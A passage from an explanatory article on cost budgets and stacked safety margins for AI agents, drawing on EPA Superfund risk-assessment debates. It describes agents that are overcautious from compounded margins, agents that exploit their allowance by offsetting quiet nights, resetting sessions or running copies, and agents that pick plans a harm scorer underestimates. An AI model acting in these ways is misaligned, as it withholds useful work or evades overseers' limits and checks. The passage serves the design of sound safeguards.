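|---|---|---|
| One margin, on the final cost | 6 | 42 |
| Three pessimistic factors | 2.1 | 18.9 |
| The same, with a tighter limit | 1.7 | 15.5 |
| The same, with a tighter limit and a buffer | 1.5 | 14.1 |

The agent loses two thirds of its usefulness to margins that each looked sensible. Removing the budget would show that it holds the agent back, but not that the margins are the cause. Designers can check the margins by counting how often the actual cost exceeds the original limit of 6. A single margin at the 95th percentile should allow about 50 overruns in 1,000 simulated nights, while all the margins in the table together would probably allow none or one.

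### The dispute over Superfund

Regulators ran into the same problem decades ago. Under its Superfund program, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) cleans up hazardous waste sites. It estimates the cancer risk at a site by multiplying factors such as the concentration of a chemical, how much water people drink and how many years they are exposed. Burmaster and Harris (1993), in *The Magnitude of Compounding Conservatisms in Superfund Risk Assessments*, pointed out that EPA had already chosen a target risk and decided that no more than 5 to 10 percent of the people who might be exposed should face a higher one. They argued that its guidance then compounded cautious assumptions, so clean-ups had to be far more protective than EPA's own criteria required.

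Bogen (1994), in *A Note on Compounded Conservatism*, described the effect in general terms and called it "creeping safety". Its size depends on the number of factors, their relative uncertainties and the chosen percentile. Cullen (1994), in *Measures of Compounding Conservatism in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, compared two measures of it: the ratio of the estimate to the intended percentile of the final risk, and the percentile at which the estimate actually falls. For the three factors with σ = 0.5, the ratio is 2.8 and the estimate falls at the 99.8th percentile. Cullen also examined five published simulations and found that cautious assumptions compound dramatically in some cases but not in others.

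EPA replied to this kind of criticism in a 2004 staff paper. It accepted the arithmetic for factors with the same spread and shape, but said that real factors rarely share either. Often one factor, such as the concentration, varies a thousandfold while the others hardly vary. If the logarithms of three factors have standard deviations of 1.5, 0.1 and 0.1, taking all three at their 95th percentiles gives only the 97th percentile of the product. Taking the first at its median and the other two at their 95th percentiles gives the 59th.

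EPA also noted that its Superfund calculations mix high and average values. For drinking water, it combines a high daily intake and a long exposure with an average body weight. These are good reasons not to assume that every estimate is extremely cautious. But the staff paper concedes that nobody can tell where an estimate falls in the range of plausible risks without a detailed uncertainty analysis, so these reasons alone can't show how cautious the estimate for a particular site is.

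One member of a National Academies committee had raised a different objection in *The Case for "Plausible Conservatism" in Choosing and Altering Defaults*. A few huge values can pull the average of an extremely uncertain quantity above its 95th percentile. For a lognormal quantity, this happens when the typical error is a factor of about 25 or more in either direction. If three such quantities are multiplied, each with a typical error of a factor of 33, the product of their 95th percentiles is at the 99.8th percentile of the result but is only a third of the average. An estimate that is extremely cautious by percentile can therefore still be too low for a budget on average cost.

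EPA's staff paper has a simpler example of this. Of 100 soil samples, 97 contain 1 part per million of a pollutant and the other three contain 50, 100 and 1,700. The 95th percentile is 1, but the average is about 19.5 (the paper prints 1.947, apparently because of a misplaced decimal point). Similarly, the policy that loses 100 customer records on one night in 1,000 has a 95th percentile of zero, so a margin based on that percentile gives no protection.

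Applying one margin to the final result prevents compounding. EPA's *RAGS Volume 3 Part A* (2001) explains how to do this at Superfund sites. Analysts describe each uncertain factor with a distribution instead of a single cautious value. A computer then draws a value for every factor, calculates the risk and repeats this many times. The risk manager chooses a percentile between the 90th and the 99.9th of the resulting risks, with the 95th as the recommended starting point.

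The guidance warns that results near the 99.9th percentile can be unstable. It also requires analysts to account for correlations between factors. If three factors always rise and fall together, the product of their 95th percentiles is the 95th percentile of the result, so the caution doesn't compound. For human health, the guidance applies the method only to exposure and keeps fixed values for toxicity, so any margins built into those values remain.

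The company can do the same with its agent by repeatedly sampling all the uncertain factors together, calculating the cost each time, and comparing one percentile of the results with the original limit. The other teams then have to give up their separate margins or justify them as part of the simulated uncertainty. If a simulation isn't possible and the three factors are independent and equally spread, taking each at its 83rd percentile gives the 95th percentile of the product.

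### Agents that use the whole allowance

An agent that maximizes usefulness treats its budget as an amount to use, even if the company meant it as an emergency ceiling, because nothing in the agent's objective rewards staying lower. In the building test by Pandit and colleagues, average discomfort ended within 2 percent of the budget whether the budget was 2, 20 or 30.

If the company would not accept an agent that used all of every budget every night, the limits are too loose. Three budgets can each seem acceptable but be too loose together, because the people who set them imagined the agent near one limit and well below the other two. Designers should therefore examine plans that reach all the limits at once.

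They can also see how much performance a lower budget would sacrifice. In the one-variable example, lowering the budget from 9 to 8 reduces usefulness by only 3 percent, from 49.5 to 48, but lowering it from 6 to 5 reduces it by 11 percent. For the drone, a budget of 1.75 cm instead of 2 cm raises the lowest achievable tracking error by about 7 percent. Where the multiplier is low, extra safety sacrifices little performance, so the company should usually lower the budget. Lowering it is safer than relying on the agent to leave some of its allowance unused.

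### Quiet nights that pay for harmful ones

A limit on a long-run average allows a large loss after a period of small ones. With an average limit of 0.1 records per night, an agent that loses nothing for 30 nights can lose three records the next night and stay within the limit. Ordinary dual ascent allows this because its multiplier depends on past losses and falls after nights under the limit.

Pandit and colleagues show how badly an average can hide this. If a policy's expected cost is alternately ε above and ε below the budget, the overruns and savings cancel, and their sum never exceeds ε. Yet the policy is over budget half the time. The better measure adds up only the overruns:

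V = Σ max(cₜ − b, 0)

where cₜ is the expected cost of the policy in period t. After T periods it equals εT/2.

Designers have to estimate each cₜ from repeated tests of the same policy before they apply this formula. Suppose a policy loses one record on one night in ten and the limit is 0.1. Its expected cost per night is 0.1, which doesn't exceed the limit. But adding up the overruns night by night would count 0.9 for every lost record, which would enforce a much stricter limit.

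Offsetting can also occur between situations. An agent may exceed its budget when backups are old and make up for it by staying under budget when they are fresh. Breaking the costs down by situation as well as by date would reveal this.

Pandit and colleagues fix this by recalculating the multiplier each time. If the estimated cost is within the budget, the multiplier is zero. Otherwise, it is the smallest value that brings the estimated cost back to the budget, which the program finds by repeatedly halving the search range. If the cost jumps from above the budget to below it at a single value, the program mixes the policies on either side of the jump. Past savings don't affect the multiplier. They prove that V grows roughly as √T if some policy meets the budget with room to spare and the models that estimate the costs come from a finite set that includes the correct one. A version of the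 method enforces the budget separately in every situation, but it needs a safe option in each one.

On the drone and the building, the new method's V was six to nine times lower than that of two methods that rely on past overruns. It also stayed closer to the best possible performance, with a total shortfall on the drone of 57, compared with 94 for dual ascent. But dual ascent took about 10,000 flights to settle, and more than half of its overruns on the drone came from that period, so much of the improvement comes from a better start. The new method can also exceed the budget while it is still learning the costs. It handles only one budget and makes one choice per episode, so it would need further work before it could control several mechanisms in an agent that makes long plans.

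### Resets and copies

Most budgets apply to one episode of one agent, so the total allowance grows with the number of episodes and agents. If the customer-records agent gets a new budget each session and can decide when a session ends, it can get ten budgets for one job by splitting the job into ten sessions. Twenty copies of the agent doing the same would get 200 budgets in total.

Probabilities grow in a similar way. If each copy has a 0.1 percent chance of causing a disaster each night, 20 independent copies have about a 2 percent chance per night, and a disaster within a year is almost certain. Real copies aren't independent because they share the same flaws, so it's less likely that any of them fails on a given night but more likely that many fail together.

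Designers can test the budget by giving the same large job to one agent in one session, to one agent over ten sessions, and to 20 copies of the agent. If the total cost rises with the number of sessions or copies, the budget isn't limiting what the company cares about.

The fix is to track the remaining budget in a shared account outside the agents' control. The budget should refill by the calendar, not whenever an agent starts a new session. Each copy must reserve part of the budget before it acts, because two copies that each see 4 units left could otherwise both use 3. Afterward, it returns what it didn't use.

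Shared accounts can bring back excess caution if every copy reserves a generous margin. Suppose 20 copies have independent, normally distributed costs, each with a mean and standard deviation of 1. If each copy reserves its own 95th percentile, together they reserve 53 units, but the 95th percentile of their total cost is 27. As with the three factors, one margin on the total is enough. If the copies tend to fail together, the company should reserve closer to 53.

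### Costs that the scorer misses

Calibration can correct a scorer's average error, but an agent that searches many plans will tend to find those whose cost the scorer underestimates. Suppose the limit is 4, the agent considers plans with a true cost of 6, and the scorer's errors are normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. A plan passes only if the scorer underestimates its cost by at least 2, which happens 2.3 percent of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one plan passes is 21 percent with ten such plans and 90 percent with 100.

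Designers therefore need to check the scorer on plans that the finished agent chose, not just on a typical sample. They can measure the actual harm from these plans independently of the scorer, for example by comparing the database with the previous day's backup. Plans just below the limit deserve extra attention. If auditors find no hidden harm on 300 randomly chosen nights, they can be 95 percent confident that it occurs on less than about 1 percent of nights. Lowering this to 0.1 percent would take about 3,000 such nights.

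If the audit finds hidden harm, designers can retrain the scorer on the plans it scored wrongly and then repeat the audit on new plans. They should keep at least one measure of harm out of training, because an agent trained against a measure may have learned to get around it.

### The missing experiment

A limited search of research since 2025 found no experiment comparing budgets with summed penalties in a single agent that has separate mechanisms for impact, divergence and risk. The case for budgets therefore rests on mathematics, small examples and studies of related problems.

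The nearest result is the driving experiment in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, where a model with three safety targets did better than four models with fixed weights. But the targets all concerned driving errors, and the researchers didn't test each one alone and in combination, so the experiment can't show how much of the difference came from stacking. Two robotics papers are less relevant because neither is about an agent with several kinds of caution. *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (2025) adapts the weights on rewards and penalties while a robot learns to move, and *Constraints as Rewards* (2025) defines a robot's whole task through constraints and tunes their weights automatically.

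For the missing comparison, researchers would first train an agent with each of the three mechanisms alone, choose a penalty weight that works well, measure the resulting cost and use that cost as the budget. They would then train agents with every combination of mechanisms, once with the penalties and once with the budgets, keeping the weights and budgets fixed. There would be 15 settings, including one with no mechanisms, and five random seeds for each would require 75 training runs.

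A fair test also needs agents whose penalty weights researchers have tuned together, using as much computing time as they used to get the budgets working. Otherwise, the test would compare budgets only with untuned penalties. The tasks should include some in which the three costs rise together and some in which they conflict, because budgets should help in the first case but may not in the second. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, could be a starting point. It has adjustable limits and five types of constraint, which cover hazards, speed, height, forbidden contact with the ground and leaving a permitted area. Researchers would have to add measures of impact and divergence.

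If usefulness holds steady with budgets as mechanisms are added but falls with the original penalties, the penalties are stacking and budgets prevent it. If the jointly tuned penalties do as well as budgets, the main advantage of budgets is that they need less tuning. The researchers would also have to measure harm independently, since agents with budgets might be more useful only because they use their whole allowance and do more damage.
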